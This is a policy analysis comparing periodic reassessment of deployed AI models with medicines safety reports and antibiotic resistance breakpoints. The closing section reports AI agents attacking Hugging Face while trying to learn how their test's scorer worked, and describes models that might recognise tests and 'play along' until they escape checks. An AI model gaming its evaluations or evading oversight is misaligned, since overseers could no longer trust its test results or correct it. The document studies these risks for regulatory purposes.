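OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) goes further and covers deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it moves to outside customers. It also monitors its most capable models in most settings after release. But these required reviews alone would not lead to a retest of a model already on sale to outside customers, however long it stayed in service, because it has no further stage to reach.

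## Periodic safety reports for medicines and how far the comparison holds

A medicine can stay on sale for decades with the same active ingredient, yet EU law requires most manufacturers to submit periodic safety update reports (PSURs) on its benefits and risks at set intervals, even if nothing has gone wrong. The Code of Practice asks for a similar report on the most capable AI models every six months, but exempts models that have not changed. The record of PSURs shows what regular reports on an unchanged product can achieve, although differences between medicines and AI models limit the comparison.

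### What approval trials miss

Manufacturers test a medicine in clinical trials before it goes on sale. These trials have trouble finding side effects that are rare or slow to appear, because they involve relatively few patients and last a limited time. Researchers also select the patients, so the results may not hold for everyone who later takes the medicine (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018, *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*).

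For a medicine meant for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening, the 1994 international guideline ICH E1 suggests that about 1,500 people take it before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular reaction, the upper limit on its true rate is 1 in 500 under the 3/n rule. For a reaction that appears only after a year of use, the 100 long-term patients give a limit of 3 in 100.

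Suppose a reaction affects one patient in 10,000. Trials with 1,500 patients have about a 14% chance of including at least one case, and the researchers might well put a single case down to coincidence. If a million people later take the medicine, about 100 will have the reaction.

Some harms emerge only with longer use. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 2004, five years after its approval, because a longer trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months. Other harms mainly affect groups that are rare in trials, such as very old people and people with several illnesses. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates the regulation of medicines in the EU, examined reports of elderly people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a disease spread by mosquitoes.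 EudraVigilance, EMA's database of suspected side effects, played a central role in that assessment, according to the agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

Tests of an AI model before release have much the same limits as trials of a medicine before approval. But a medicine's harmful effects exist from the first day of sale, and regulators learn about them as more people take it. With an AI model, some of the harm depends on attacks that nobody had invented at release.

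### How PSURs developed

Periodic safety update reports (PSURs) in their current form go back to 1992, when an international working group of medical scientists proposed a common summary of a medicine's safety record. A harmonised format followed in 1996. The reports then grew very long. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management of biopharmaceuticals* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse et al., 2012) examined 70 of them from 2008 to 2010 and found a median length of 396 pages and a maximum of 30,901. Without the appendices listing individual cases, the median was 69 pages. The regulators' assessments had a median length of 17 pages.

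In 2012 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together regulators and the pharmaceutical industry, adopted a new format, E2C(R2), and renamed the document the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report, though the EU still calls it a PSUR. Companies must now analyse the overall balance of benefits and risks. They no longer routinely list every case, because they report individual cases separately to EMA's database.

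*Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as later amended, requires the company to summarise the data on a medicine's benefits and risks in each periodic safety report, including the results of all studies and what they could mean for the medicine's authorisation. The company must also evaluate scientifically whether the benefits still outweigh the risks, using all available evidence, including trials in patients and illnesses for which the medicine is not authorised. Finally, it must provide all its sales data and any prescription data it holds, with an estimate of how many people have taken the medicine.

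### When a report is due

For newer medicines, the marketing authorisation, which is the official permission to sell the medicine, specifies how often the company must report. The directive also contains a standard cycle, which originally served medicines authorised before July 2012 without a schedule of their own:

- at least every six months from authorisation until the medicine goes on sale
- at least every six months for the first two years on sale
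- once a year for the next two years
- every three years after that

EMA can replace these intervals through its list of EU reference dates. EMA's current guidance, *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, states that the list is legally binding and overrides both the standard cycle and the schedule in a medicine's authorisation. The list gives each active substance a single reporting date and interval, so regulators can assess together all the medicines that contain it. EMA updates the list every month as new safety information arrives, and changes normally take effect six months later. National authorities can also request a report at any time.

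Regulators can therefore shorten the interval for a medicine that worries them and lengthen it for one that does not. The Code has no equivalent. Its six-month interval is the same for every qualifying model, and the exceptions take effect without a decision by the AI Office.

In the United States, federal regulations (21 CFR 314.80) require a report every three months for the first three years after approval and every year after that. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can extend quarterly reporting or bring it back later, for example after it approves a major new use. It also accepts reports in the ICH format from companies that obtain a waiver.

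### Who assesses the report and what can follow

Each PSUR covers the period up to a cut-off date. The company has 70 days after that date to submit the report if it covers a year or less, and 90 days if it covers more. EMA checks only the technical format at this stage. The assessment then follows a fixed timetable:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The assessment begins |
| 60 | The lead assessor, from a national regulator, completes a preliminary report |
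| 90 | The company and other member states send comments |
| 105 | The lead assessor updates the report if necessary |
| 120 | EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, adopts a recommendation |
| 134 | If the PRAC wants a change, a second body gives its opinion or position |

The PRAC can recommend leaving the authorisation unchanged, varying it, suspending it or revoking it. If it recommends no change, the procedure ends on day 120. A variation usually changes the wording of the product information, the official text for doctors and patients, for example by adding a side effect or warning. If the European Commission has to make the final decision, that can take another 67 days. The result is binding on every company selling an affected medicine.

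The procedure is thorough but slow. If a problem first appears just after the cut-off date for one six-monthly report, a binding decision on the next report can take about 15 months: six months until the next cut-off date, 70 days for submission, 134 days for assessment and 67 days for the Commission. With a three-year interval, the total is nearly four years. Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 within three weeks of the Amazon finding, so a procedure this slow could not be the main response to a published jailbreak.

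EMA and the national regulators are meant to handle urgent problems outside the PSUR procedure. They continuously search the side-effect database for signals, meaning information that suggests a medicine may be causing harm, and can start an urgent review without waiting for a PSUR. In 2025 the chikungunya vaccine signal led to a referral, a separate EU procedure for deciding what should happen to a medicine.

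### How often PSURs lead to changes

The PRAC issued 906 recommendations on PSURs in 2025, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, and the annual total has stayed between about 850 and 910 since 2021. A single recommendation can cover many medicines with the same active substance. Pink Sheet (2017), a trade publication, reported that nearly one in five assessments led to a change in product information in 2016, when the PRAC issued 791 recommendations. If that share still held, about 180 of the 2025 assessments would have led to a change.

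Ebbers and colleagues found a higher share in a narrower group of medicines, biopharmaceuticals, which are therapeutic proteins made with biotechnology. Of the 70 PSURs, 26 (37%) led regulators to require a change to the product information. Leaving aside two products that were already suspended, no assessment concluded that the overall balance of benefits and risks had changed.

Periodic reports can be useful even if they create a lot of paperwork and lead to few important decisions. A new warning can prevent harm even if the medicine stays on sale, and it is also useful to find that the balance of benefits and risks has not changed. The study has no control group, because every company had to file reports, so it cannot show whether regulators would have found the same problems without them.

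In 66% of the assessments, regulators also found quality problems in the company's work or asked it to present its risk data differently. These companies had long experience of writing such reports in an established format. AI companies have far less experience to draw on, so their first Model Reports probably have comparable problems.

Regulators required changes to the product information after 15% of the reports on biopharmaceuticals authorised for more than ten years, compared with 46% for newer ones. The share was highest, at 54%, for products authorised for five to ten years, although this may partly reflect longer reporting periods. The groups were small, with 20 to 26 reports in each.

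Even so, an old medicine can turn out to have unknown risks. Insani and colleagues studied 172 signals that the PRAC assessed between 2012 and 2016, and 101 of them led to an update of the product information. Of those updates, 54 concerned medicines that had been on the market for more than 15 years. The study does not report how many older medicines were on sale, so we cannot tell from it how likely any one of them was to need an update. But regulators were still learning important things about products whose chemistry had not changed for well over a decade.

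### Whether the report or the signal comes first

A PSUR may reveal a problem first, or it may only confirm what regulators already knew from a signal. The evidence is old. Ebbers and colleagues cite a 2010 study that traced the earliest detection of 64% of a selection of adverse reactions to PSURs. In their own earlier work, PSURs contributed to 38% of regulatory actions on a sample of biopharmaceuticals after approval. The two figures measure different things, because a PSUR can contribute to an action without being the first to reveal the problem.

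Both come from a time when regulators relied less on automatic searches of side-effect reports. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) looked back at 405 important side effects that regulators had added to product information between 2003 and 2007, and asked when a statistical search of the EudraVigilance database would have picked them up. The search would have found 217 of them earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have found 79 later and missed 109. Regulators would have had to examine about seven statistical alerts for each side effect they caught early.

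Regulators now run these searches routinely. In 2025 they reviewed 1,201 potential signals and confirmed 60, which the PRAC assessed. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to updated product information and eight were awaiting assessment as part of a PSUR. If the 2016 share still holds, PSURs probably lead to several times as many updates as signals do. But nobody appears to publish what proportion of those updates currently concern problems that no signal had revealed.

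From 2018 to 2025, EMA ran a pilot in which manufacturers monitored its database for selected substances and notified regulators of signals. Regulators received 61 notifications, considered 13 valid and confirmed one. EMA ended the pilot when the law changed. Companies could also report concerns in other ways, including in PSURs, so these figures do not measure everything they found. The results are still a reason for caution about letting AI providers monitor their own models and decide which events are serious enough to report.

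### The PSUR and the Model Report compared

| | EU medicines: PSUR | EU Code of Practice: Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Six months at first, then yearly, then every three years, unless regulators choose otherwise | Six months for a provider's most capable models |
| Content | Benefits, risks, sales and number of users, using all available evidence | Reasons for accepting the model's systemic risks, with tests and safeguards |
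| Reviewer | National assessor and EMA's safety committee, on a fixed timetable | AI Office, with no deadline for an assessment |
| Main exemptions | Most generic medicines | Unchanged models, "similarly safe" models and models about to be replaced |
| Public access | Regulators publish many outcomes, but outsiders usually have to request the report itself | A summary, unless the model is similarly safe for every risk |
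| Possible consequences | Change, suspension or loss of the authorisation; fines | Measures and fines under the AI Act |

The Code matches the most intensive phase of the medicines cycle, and a model on sale for two years would never reach the yearly phase. But a medicine still requires scheduled reports if it doesn't change. Suppose a provider releases an imaginary model, Plover, on 1 September 2026 and then leaves it unchanged. If Plover were a medicine on the standard cycle, its first report would cover the period to 1 March 2027 and be due by 10 May. Under the Code, Plover's provider would not have to submit any scheduled reports.

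A PSUR must also weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks. This allows regulators to keep a dangerous cancer drug on the market because patients would die sooner without it. A Model Report concerns only whether the systemic risks are acceptable. Including benefits would make some decisions fairer, such as whether to restrict a model that defenders use to find software flaws. But it would also give providers a new argument for keeping a model with weak safeguards on the market, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are much harder to measure than those of a drug for one disease.

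The largest practical difference is that regulators must assess a PSUR by a set deadline. The directive requires an assessment report within 60 days, comments within 30 more, and a recommendation from the PRAC. Neither the AI Act nor the Code obliges the AI Office to assess a Model Report by a given date or to publish a conclusion, so an unsatisfactory report could go unread without anyone breaking a rule.

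The number of reports would not make such an obligation impractical. If 15 providers each had two models that needed a report every six months, the AI Office would receive 60 a year, about a fifteenth of what the PRAC handles. Each might take more work to assess than a medicine report, since the PRAC can rely on established methods and on assessors in national agencies across the EU. EMA got 91.4% of its income from evaluating medicines and other business-related activities, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). The AI Office depends instead on the EU budget, which makes its capacity harder to expand as the number of models grows.

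### Generic medicines and similarly safe models

EU law exempts most generic medicines from routine PSURs because they contain the same active substance as an established product, and another company is already reporting on that substance. This resembles the Code's exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to a reference model, but the medicines rule has three protections that the Code's exemption lacks or only partly provides.

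The manufacturer of a generic has to apply the result of the PSUR assessment even though it did not take part. *PSURs (Periodic safety update reports)*, guidance from the Italian medicines regulator AIFA, states that this is a legal obligation for exempt medicines with the same active ingredients. If regulators add a warning to the original product, the generic gets it too. Under the Code, a new finding about a reference model affects the dependent model only if the reference model loses its status, and the provider then has six months to deal with it.

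Regulators can also cancel the exemption and demand PSURs from makers of generics, either because of a safety concern or because nobody else is reporting on the substance, as can happen when the original manufacturer stops selling its product. Under the Code, the reference model may itself be exempt because it has not changed. The provider would then owe no scheduled report on either model, and two exemptions that each seem reasonable could leave a whole group of models without scheduled reassessment.

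The last protection is that a generic has the same active substance as the original, and regulators normally require evidence that the body absorbs it in much the same way. Two AI models that score alike on light benchmarks can still respond differently to the same attack. The comparison therefore supports exempting exact copies of a model offered under different names, since tests of one copy apply to the others if the surrounding safeguards are the same. It gives much less support to exempting a separately trained model. In the United States, makers of generics also have to file periodic reports.

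### Public access and sanctions

Regulators do not routinely publish PSURs, which Ebbers and colleagues noted made it harder for outsiders to judge how useful the system is. However, EMA does not consider the data in them commercially confidential, and it can release a redacted report on request under its rules on access to documents. Assessment results are easier to find. Anyone can search EMA's website by substance for the outcomes of joint assessments of nationally authorised medicines, according to HMA, the network of the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies. EMA also publishes data from its side-effect database, which covered 4,525 active substances at the end of 2025.

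Doctors and researchers can learn what regulators decided about a medicine and see much of the evidence, though they must request the company's own analysis. For AI models, the Code requires providers to publish at most a summary. No public database records which safeguards have failed or what the AI Office concluded about a Model Report. Publishing every failure could help attackers, but the AI Office could publish its conclusions without describing the attacks.

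The sanctions also work differently because a company cannot legally sell a medicine without an authorisation. After a PSUR, regulators can change, suspend or revoke that authorisation. For medicines authorised across the EU, the Commission can also fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for neglecting its safety duties. A model needs no authorisation, so the AI Office would have to use its powers under the AI Act to restrict it or remove it from the market. The AI Office would have to justify that step, whereas a drug company has to show that its product still deserves its authorisation.

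A medicine's initial authorisation normally lasts five years, after which the company must apply for a renewal. In most cases the renewed authorisation has no end date. The Commission's 2023 proposal, which would repeal the 2001 directive, would generally abolish this renewal and make authorisations open-ended from the start. The Commission reasoned that continuous monitoring makes a separate renewal unnecessary. The European Parliament (2024) adopted its position on the proposal in April 2024, and the EU institutions have since reached a political agreement on the reform. The Commission's reasoning also counts against expiry dates for models, but only if models are monitored as well as medicines are.

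### A report update rather than a new trial

A PSUR brings together new information about a medicine since the last report. The company does not repeat the trials that led to approval, and EMA says that final reports of new studies go through a separate procedure. When regulators need new evidence, they can require a safety study after authorisation. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to a PSUR is an update of the Model Report based on monitoring, incidents and published research, while a retest is closer to the safety study.

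A PSUR-style report for Plover in May would have to discuss a jailbreak researchers published in January, but it could honestly omit one that attackers had kept secret, because it would draw only on what the provider knew. Medicines regulators do not routinely fill such gaps themselves. In an earlier version of its guidance, EMA did not expect assessors to search the literature or the database proactively for each PSUR, beyond their ordinary signal detection. The company had to supply and discuss new findings.

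The medicines system therefore gives some support to regular reports on an unchanged model, but less to regular retesting. It does not repeat trials because a large trial takes years, costs a great deal and exposes patients to risk, and because it becomes unethical to give some patients an inferior treatment once doctors know which one works better. Retesting a model raises few of these problems and is much cheaper, so AI regulators could reasonably ask for more new testing than medicines regulators do.

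### Where the comparison breaks down

Safety reports for medicines become less frequent as a medicine gets older, but copying that schedule would be a mistake for an AI model that attackers are still studying. Regulators can accumulate evidence about a medicine year after year because nobody is trying to make the molecule more harmful, and it stays equally safe for a patient unless the patient's health changes. The longer intervals make sense because each new report is less likely to contain a surprise. Evidence about a model's safeguards does not accumulate in the same way. A year without a successful attack is evidence only about the attacks people tried that year, and a new method can make much of it irrelevant.

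A lack of harm reports is also weaker evidence of safety for AI models than for medicines. Patients and doctors often fail to report side effects, but they have no reason to hide them. If a million people take a medicine and nobody reports liver failure, regulators have fairly good evidence that the medicine rarely causes it. Attackers stay silent, so if an AI provider receives no reports, its safeguards may be holding or somebody may have found a very effective way around them.

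Regulators also have far more data on medicines than on AI models. In 2025, EMA's database received almost 1.8 million post-authorisation reports of suspected side effects, and it holds nearly 18 million individual cases. Companies can use sales and prescription figures to estimate how many people took a medicine, and so turn the number of reports into a rough rate of harm. No comparable public system exists for AI models.

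The position is more mixed than these figures suggest, because a provider that runs its own model may have records of what people asked and what the model answered. Few drug companies know that much about how patients use their products. But the provider usually cannot see what a user does with an answer, so it may not know whether any harm followed. A drug company, by contrast, may know that a patient suffered liver failure without knowing exactly how the patient took the drug. Regulators would learn most by linking records of use with evidence of harm, for example by checking the provider's records after a cyberattack. For open-weight models running on other people's computers, the provider has neither kind of evidence.

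Companies also replace models much sooner than medicines. In the study by Ebbers and colleagues, the biopharmaceuticals had been authorised for a median of 6.9 years when the company submitted the first report in the sample. A provider may replace its best model within months, which leaves less time to collect experience with each model, and most customers could move to the successor before a long assessment ends. A regulator could partly make up for this by assessing related models together, as the PRAC does for medicines with the same active substance, and checking whether an attack on one works on the others.

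These differences weaken the case for relying on accumulated reports but strengthen the case for checking an unchanged model on a fixed date. The record of reports is short, and the worst attackers don't report what they do. Fixed checks matter more for a model than for a medicine because attackers target the model's safeguards, while a medicine's chemistry has no attackers.

### Antibiotics, where the opponent does adapt

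Medicines generally don't act against targets that adapt to them, and bacteria are the main exception. An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, so the drug can become less effective over time even though its chemistry stays the same. Bacteria can also spread resistance by exchanging genes.

Hospital laboratories test for antibiotic resistance by growing bacteria from a patient in several concentrations of the drug and finding the lowest one that stops visible growth. They compare this concentration with a threshold, called a breakpoint, to judge whether the drug is likely to work at a normal dose. Both the bacteria and scientists' understanding of them change, so an old breakpoint can lead to the wrong conclusion.

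In 2010 the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), an American standards organisation, lowered the breakpoint for the antibiotic meropenem against a large family of gut bacteria from 4 to 1 microgram per millilitre. For the same drug and the same measurement of 2 micrograms per millilitre, a laboratory would have reported the bacteria as susceptible before the change and as intermediate afterwards, a result that warns doctors the usual treatment may fail.

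Section 511A of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2016, requires the FDA to evaluate, at least every six months, any appropriate new or updated breakpoint standards from recognised standards organisations. The FDA then announces in a notice on its website whether it accepts them, accepts only some of them or withdraws its recognition of older ones. Each year it must also compile these notices and invite public comment. The law moved the breakpoints from the labels of individual drugs to an FDA website, so an update no longer has to wait for each manufacturer to revise its label.

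This duty is narrower than a six-monthly reassessment of every antibiotic, because the FDA does not have to run new experiments or decide again whether each drug should stay on the market. If the standards organisations have published nothing new, the agency may have little to evaluate. But the FDA must keep to the six-month schedule whether or not a manufacturer has changed its drug, whereas the Code exempts unchanged models from the six-month report.

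Antibiotics also show that regulators can update the standard for many products without asking each company to judge its own. For AI models, a standards body could maintain a common set of attacks and a minimum level of resistance, perhaps measured in expert hours or in the cost of a working jailbreak. The AI Office could review both every six months and apply the new standard to all models in service. A provider whose model fell short of the common standard could no longer argue that its own safety margin already covered a new kind of attack. MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum have begun to develop shared measures, though these lack the legal standing of the FDA's list.

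A new threshold would not be enough by itself, because a model's old test results come from old attacks. Hospital laboratories avoid this problem by applying new breakpoints to bacteria from current patients. A model would need to be tested with current attacks and judged by an up-to-date standard.

When one kind of bacteria becomes resistant to an antibiotic, the drug often stays on sale, and doctors can stop using it against those bacteria while still using it against others. A provider can similarly restrict a model's help with software flaws and leave its other uses alone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This makes regular reassessment less threatening to providers, because a poor result in one area of risk need not end sales of the whole model.

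Some laboratories kept using old breakpoints for years after the standards changed, partly because their automated testing machines still had the old values built in. The provider of a hosted model could probably adopt a new standard faster because it controls the servers, but companies that run open-weight models on their own computers could lag as the laboratories did.

The parallel is weakest for attacks that people keep secret. Doctors have a reason to send samples for resistance testing when patients fail to recover, but someone with a secret jailbreak does not submit it for testing. A standards body can set a threshold only for the kinds of attack that its experts know about or can invent.

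## Whether approval before release is enough

People who favour a single approval before release usually want monitoring and quick repairs to follow it. Their critics want the provider to reassess the model at set times, even if nobody has reported a problem. In the EU, a model needs no authorisation, so the provider itself decides on the first approval, but several authors have proposed giving that decision to a regulator.

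### What licensing proposals ask for after approval

Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence that it is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop wrote after interviewing 20 experts, recommends this kind of approval for general-purpose models. It concludes that these models may pose risks at least as great as those of medical devices in the FDA's highest-risk category. But it also recommends continuous evaluations and audits, and a legal duty for developers, hosting services and companies that build on a model to restrict, suspend or retire it after misuse or a security failure. Stein and Dunlop expect that more of the checking may have to happen after release, because a general-purpose model, unlike a device the FDA reviews, has no single narrow setting in which to judge it.

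*Certified Safe* (2024) models its proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft types. It argues that certificates "need not require regular renewal" because AI advances so fast, presumably since most models would retire before a renewal came due. Even with a permanent certificate, the regulator and the developer would periodically test the model together, using the best elicitation methods of the day, and the regulator could suspend or revoke the certificate. The proposal sets no interval for these tests, which would measure what the model can do. Inspectors would check that the developer still uses the approved safeguards, but this would not show that the safeguards still withstand attack.

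The AI Now Institute (2024), an American policy research group, thinks FDA-style review suits finished applications best and may be unworkable for the general-purpose models underneath them. Its main argument for reviewing products before sale, set out in *What does the FDA do*, is that the manufacturer must then prove that a product is safe, while later enforcement often comes long after the harm. This argument is also relevant after release, because without a scheduled reassessment the burden of proof falls on whoever suspects that a model has become unsafe. A scheduled reassessment would put the burden back on the provider.

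### Four premises and the objections to them

The case against relying on one approval has four premises:

- A safety verdict holds only against the attacks that testers tried.
- Attacks improve while the model is in service.
- The resulting harm can be serious.
- Retesting finds problems that monitoring misses.

Testing gives some evidence about untried attacks, and would be pointless if it did not. If thousands of hours of testing produce no universal jailbreak, that is good evidence that the next attacker will not find one in an afternoon. Some verdicts do not depend on attacks. If a model cannot help build a weapon even with its refusals switched off, a jailbreak will not make it able to, although better tools might.

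The premise does hold for verdicts that depend on safeguards, as verdicts on the most capable models do. In its June statement, Anthropic said people would probably eventually find universal jailbreaks, so even the provider did not treat its clean result as permanent. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe further risks that attacking a model in a laboratory would not reveal, such as bad interactions with other organisations' systems or harms that take time to develop.

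Defenders of a single approval can reply that defences improve as well as attacks. Anthropic repaired Fable 5's filter within weeks, and an old jailbreak adds less once stronger rival models are available. Nobody has measured how well an unchanged model's safeguards hold up over time, so it is uncertain whether attacks or defences gain more. But that uncertainty is a reason to check, because defences improve mainly for the models that a provider is still working on.

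A change in how customers can use a model may enable misuse even if attackers' methods don't improve. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit on customer requests after a long period of safe use. Programs that let the model work by itself, which used to stall a few minutes into every hour, now run properly, and startups sell them to the public. The company then learns from the press that people are using these programs to destabilise a small country's government. Others turn out to be using them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. Under the EU Code of Practice, this would probably have counted as a material change, so the company would have had to reassess the model before raising the limit.

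Most jailbreaks do little serious harm. Anthropic said in June that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. It objected to recalling, over one narrow bypass, a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying that standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks AI is behind much of the increase.

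The same figures also support the premise, because a model that can find flaws on this scale for defenders could do so for anyone who got past its safeguards. According to Uuk, the organisations that wrote to EU leaders in November think this year's models brought a dramatic change in systemic risk. The premise is plausible only for a small number of models, roughly those the EU AI Act already singles out. Anthropic's objection also concerns recall, but a failed retest need not lead to one. O'Brien and colleagues list milder corrections, such as blocking particular users, limiting their requests, filtering outputs and banning high-stakes uses, and treat a full shutdown as the most drastic option.

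The premise that retesting finds what monitoring misses has the least evidence. Monitoring covers real conversations, and Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly to study jailbreaks. O'Brien and colleagues warn that monitoring teams may face more data than they can handle, that alerts can miss real cases or raise false ones, and that skilled attackers may evade detection. But there seems to be no public case of a scheduled retest of an unchanged model exposing a weakness that monitoring had missed. Amazon's bypass comes closest, because researchers found it by testing, but the testing was not scheduled, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government acted. The record of safety reports for medicines cannot confirm or refute the premise either, because it has no comparison group. For now the premise depends on reasoning about what each method can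 detect, and on the fact that AISI broke every system it had tested by the end of 2025.

### How long models stay in service

One argument for focusing on assessment before release is that providers replace models so quickly that a retest would come too late to matter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year, but between February 2024 and the middle of 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If models also left service after seven weeks, none would be in use long enough for a six-monthly assessment.

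Models stay available much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the dates on which they withdraw old models from their APIs. The table counts from the date in each version's name, which is close to its release, and uses OpenAI's planned dates as of November 2026. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and, for the two older models, an earlier copy of that page.

| Model version | Version date | Leaves the API | Months in service |
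|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 |

These are examples rather than a representative sample, but each model stayed, or will stay, in service for at least seven times the median spell at the top of the index. All would still have been on sale when a first six-monthly reassessment came due, and all but Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been on sale for the second. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. A model may therefore stay available for the Code's whole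 reporting interval after OpenAI announces its retirement.

A model's service life also depends on where people use it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its version date, although businesses can use it through the API for another year. The coding service GitHub Copilot dropped Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on 1 September 2026 and kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for individual subscribers on annual plans (GitHub, 2026). OpenAI may let some customers pay for continued access after a model's official shutdown.

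Most customers probably move to newer models well before the old ones are withdrawn, so retesting an old model would benefit fewer people. But attackers can look for the weakest safeguards on any model capable enough for their purpose, including an old one.

### A margin set in advance

A provider can also prepare for better attacks by leaving a safety margin at release. Anthropic says it sets Fable 5's cyber filters to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a further band of requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may then unlock some requests in that outer band without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic made the band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so the filters also refuse more reasonable requests.

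A wide safety margin is a good reason not to reassess a model after every published jailbreak, but the provider can learn how much of the margin remains only by testing. The provider also has a commercial reason to narrow the margin, since customers complain about refusals. A margin that nobody has checked recently therefore does little to justify a longer interval between tests.

### Acting quickly when something goes wrong

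Periodic reports are slow, but a provider that controls its servers can act within hours. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer by the day after the government's order in June. Anthropic now proposes to start introducing preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. A good emergency team would probably prevent more harm from public attacks than a good six-monthly report.

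However, speed helps only once somebody has noticed the problem and the provider is willing to act. O'Brien and colleagues point out that restricting a model can lose a company money, damage its reputation, expose it to legal claims and drive customers to less careful competitors. They recommend that developers prepare by setting triggers in advance, arranging fallback systems for customers and writing the right to restrict access into their contracts. Unlike these preparations, a scheduled reassessment forces the company to make a decision even if it would prefer not to look.

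Regular assessments could also improve emergency decisions. Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. In such a dispute, an independent assessment from a few months earlier, which stated the conditions under which its conclusions would no longer apply, would give both sides a common starting point. Such an assessment would have helped little with Fable 5, which was new, but it could help a great deal with a model that has been in service for a year.

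### Weights that nobody can recall

For open-weight models, the argument for concentrating on the period before release is nearly conclusive. O'Brien and colleagues exclude these models from their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable, and they advise developers of the most capable models to keep control over access.

That reasoning does not apply to hosted models, which the provider can still change or withdraw after a bad result. But if providers treated the option of later correction as permission to release models earlier, with less testing, reassessment could make the public less safe. A regulator should not accept a promised retest in place of adequate tests before release.

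### Who would do the testing

Retesting requires the same skilled people that new models need. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, Brussels already warns that fierce competition is leading developers to release powerful models without sufficient safety testing. Taking testers off new models to re-examine old ones could make this problem worse.

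Retesting could add a lot of work. Suppose a provider releases four models a year, keeps each in service for 16 months and retests it after six and twelve months. Once this routine is established, the provider needs 12 evaluations a year instead of four. If each takes a month, one outside team would be busy all year. If a retest took only a quarter as much work as the first test, the team would need six months.

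Some parts of a retest cost much less than they did the first time. *Certified Safe* notes that some experiments, especially automated ones, are expensive to set up but cheap to repeat. Mougan and colleagues likewise distinguish the cost of developing an evaluation from the cost of running it. A provider could therefore rerun its capability tests cheaply with newer tools. It would save much less on retesting safeguards, because that requires scarce experts to invent new attacks.

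Mougan and colleagues also think a regulator should consider whether a provider's own choices have added to its testing burden. A company that keeps many old models on sale could reduce its testing costs by retiring some of them, although customers who had built products on those models would have to switch. Mougan and colleagues add that the precautionary principle in EU law gives considerable weight to continuing evaluations until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. That supports spending more on evaluating the models whose risk is most uncertain, whether new or old.

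### Retests as a formality

A company may come to treat a required retest as paperwork, and the regulator may accept whatever it submits. Such a retest could be worse than none, because it puts a recent date on old evidence and may lead customers to trust the model more. *Certified Safe* describes how Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and, during certification, concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. That approval came before sale, so initial approvals can become formalities too.

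*An FDA for AI*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, points out that regulators cannot decide well if they cannot rely on the test data. *Certified Safe* cites this point and suggests that the regulator replicate a sample of the developer's experiments, perhaps without revealing which ones, and keep some private tests of its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants independent funding for regulators and outside evaluators, and argues that in other industries outside evaluations have consistently proved better than companies' own. These remedies cost money, and a single approval needs them as much as repeated ones do.

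### Models that recognise tests

More troubling, a model might behave differently during a test. Volkswagen did something similar with 11 million vehicles, fitting them with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in ordinary driving. It misled regulators until an employee admitted the truth in 2015. Engineers had to design those devices, but O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a deceptive AI system might, without being designed to, work out that it was in a test environment and "play along" until it could escape the checks.

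The summer's incidents give some reason to take this seriously. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test's scorer worked. The case shows that agents can act on information about a test as well as on their assigned task. It does not prove that models fake good behaviour, because the agents were not hiding dangerous abilities.

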